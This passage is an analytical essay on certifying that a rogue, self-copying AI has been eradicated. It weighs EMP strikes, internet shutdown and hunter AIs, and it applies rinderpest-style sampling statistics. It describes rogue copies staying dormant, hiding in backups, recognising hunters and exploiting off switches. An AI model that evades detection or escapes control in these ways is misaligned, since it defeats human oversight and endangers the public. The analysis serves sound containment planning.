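The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and notes that other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike. The damage would still be very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse and the effect on a device depends on its wiring and whether it is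 switched on.

Verifying eradication would be almost impossible after the explosions. Unplugged backup drives would be among the devices most likely to survive, because devices attached to long cables pick up more of the electromagnetic pulse. The explosions would also have damaged the power supplies and networks investigators needed for their search. Reports of no running copies would then be weak evidence, like a report of no cases from a town with no clinic. Vermeer warns that an AI might recover from backups, in which case people would have crippled their own infrastructure for little gain.

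Shutting down the internet would interrupt the AI's spread without destroying machines. Governments could try to disrupt the system that routes data between networks, or the one that translates website names into numerical addresses, but a capable AI might find ways around both measures. Governments could also disconnect the cables, but Vermeer counts more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and judges a complete disconnection physically impossible on any useful timescale.

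Vermeer writes that a shutdown of data routing would "contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI. Each copy would stay where it was, running or stored. The shutdown would also stop the network monitoring that might have detected the copies, so months without a detection would be weak evidence that they were gone. A shutdown would help certification most at its end, when inspectors could search one network at a time and reconnect it only after finding nothing, much as vets keep a herd in quarantine. The networks would have to be well isolated, though, and Sourbut notes that attackers can sometimes reach even computers deliberately kept off the network.

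Vermeer considers AI tools the most promising of the three, though speculative. A *hunter/killer AI* would enter infected machines and delete the rogue copies. It could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scrounge for computing power, but the restrictions that kept it under human control might also make it too weak to win. Another tool, which Vermeer calls *digital vermin*, would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed.

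The hunter would easily be the most useful to a commission because it could record every machine it searched and everything it found. Its records could provide an inventory, a count of captured copies and a sensitivity estimate from planted files, but they would leave out machines it couldn't enter and disks that weren't connected. The commission would also have to trust records written by another AI. If the rogue copies had learned to recognise the hunter, its success rate on planted files would overstate its ability to find those copies.

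Using the hunter would also create a new population of self-copying AI that somebody would have to remove and certify as gone. Digital vermin would be worse, since Vermeer treats an off switch for them as optional, partly because the rogue AI might exploit it. The vermin's heavy use of chips and networks would also hide traces of the rogue AI's running copies, and it would not affect stored copies, which need no computing power.

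His paper considers only methods with worldwide reach, so it leaves out smaller measures such as cutting the power to one data centre. These smaller measures are much easier to verify when investigators know which machines are infected, because staff can keep the disks, copy the evidence and check each machine before it goes back into use.

### Could any evidence be enough?

Some people would reject any certificate of eradication. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a warning that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", and declaring one gone is harder than shutting it down. The best argument that no evidence could suffice is that a virus must keep reaching new hosts to survive, while a stored model can sit unused until the search ends. One copy is enough to restart the population, and it might learn from public announcements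 when people had stopped looking.

Software with no intelligence of its own has escaped notice for long periods. Clark mentions a report by the security researchers SentinelLABS on fast16, a sabotage program from five years before Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet became public in 2010. A commission that accepted two or even five years without a detection as evidence of absence would not have suspected either program.

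This argument also applies to the calculations. The 10% prior for dormancy and the 20% monthly detection rate are invented, and there is no past rogue AI population to estimate them from. A commission could use reasonable numbers and reach 95% confidence that the population is gone, while critics using equally reasonable numbers reached 70%.

The opposing argument is that AI copies can't run or grow without leaving the traces described earlier. According to Nolan, the largest models have to run in data centres, where developers can monitor them and shut them down. A dormant copy does no harm, and once it starts running, the monthly chance of detection applies to it too.

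A rogue AI population becomes harder to hide as it grows. If each running copy had a 1% chance per month of being noticed, independently of the others, a single copy would usually escape notice for years, but there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies was noticed within a month. A population could then stay hidden only by staying small, and a small population of weak models might not be dangerous. On this view, the commission needs to know that people would notice a growing population in time to stop it, but it does not need to find the last file.

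The argument from visibility holds for large populations that grow from a few copies. It is weaker for a population that spread quietly over thousands of devices, stopped, and later started everywhere at once, because investigators would see no early growth. Copies of one model may also stay quiet together. Whether a population is noticed in time also depends on how quickly people can act. The slow spread that Anthropic's researchers expect on small devices would give defenders some time but would not reveal where the copies are.

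The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "gone". If it means that no copy exists anywhere, the sceptics are right about any model whose files are public or have left a controlled network and not been fully accounted for. If it means that no dangerous population is running now, good monitoring could justify the claim.

The stronger claim, that every file has gone, is out of reach, but a commission would rarely need it. Governments wanted smallpox certified so that they could stop vaccinating. The main precautions against rogue AI are patching devices, watching networks and protecting accounts, which people need against ordinary criminals anyway. Because these add little burden, the stopping rule described earlier favours keeping them even when a surviving copy is very unlikely. Emergency measures such as an internet shutdown, however, do great harm each day, and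 a commission would mostly be deciding whether to lift those.

### Claims that a commission could certify

A commission could begin with a claim about running copies on a defined set of machines. Suppose an internet provider has ten million customers' TV boxes on its network, and inspectors can test any of them with a 95% chance of recognising a running copy. By the formula vets used for rinderpest, inspectors who tested about 3,150 randomly chosen boxes would have a 95% chance of detecting an infection present in one box in a thousand, or 10,000 boxes in all. To have the same chance of detecting 100 infected boxes, they would have to test about 315,000. If the model needed 15 boxes to run, as Gemma 4 did, 100 boxes would hold at most six working copies.

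The provider could test enough boxes to issue a certificate if a software update did the checking automatically. The certificate would state that a search among these ten million boxes on a given date found no infected ones, and that the search had a 95% chance of finding at least one if 100 or more were infected. It would not cover other devices or dormant copies.

Other claims could cover some of what this one leaves out.

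| Claim | Evidence it would need | What it would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| No running population above a stated size on inspected machines | Random checks and planted test agents | Other machines, dormant copies |
| No recognisable copy of the model in inspected storage | A storage audit and planted files | Encrypted files, disconnected disks |
| Every copy that left the developer has been recovered | Complete transfer records, checked by outsiders | Models that anyone can download |
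| Every known chain of copying has ended | Records or notes linking each captured copy to its parent | Chains from which investigators captured nothing |

The third claim is the strongest, and a developer could prepare for it before any escape by keeping records that its own models cannot change. The other three could be useful together. After random checks, a storage audit and a study of captured copies, a commission could report that no large population was running on the inspected machines and that it had found no dormant copy there. It could also give the measured chance that each search would have found its target if the target had been present.

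A certificate of this kind should have an expiry date. WOAH made countries confirm their freedom from rinderpest every year, although the virus was not evolving to escape detection. New AI models appear every few months, and a search that could find this year's copies might miss next year's. The commission could therefore renew a certificate only after testing the searchers again with planted copies of recent models. If the searchers found far fewer of the planted copies than the year before, the certificate should lapse even if nobody had found a rogue copy.
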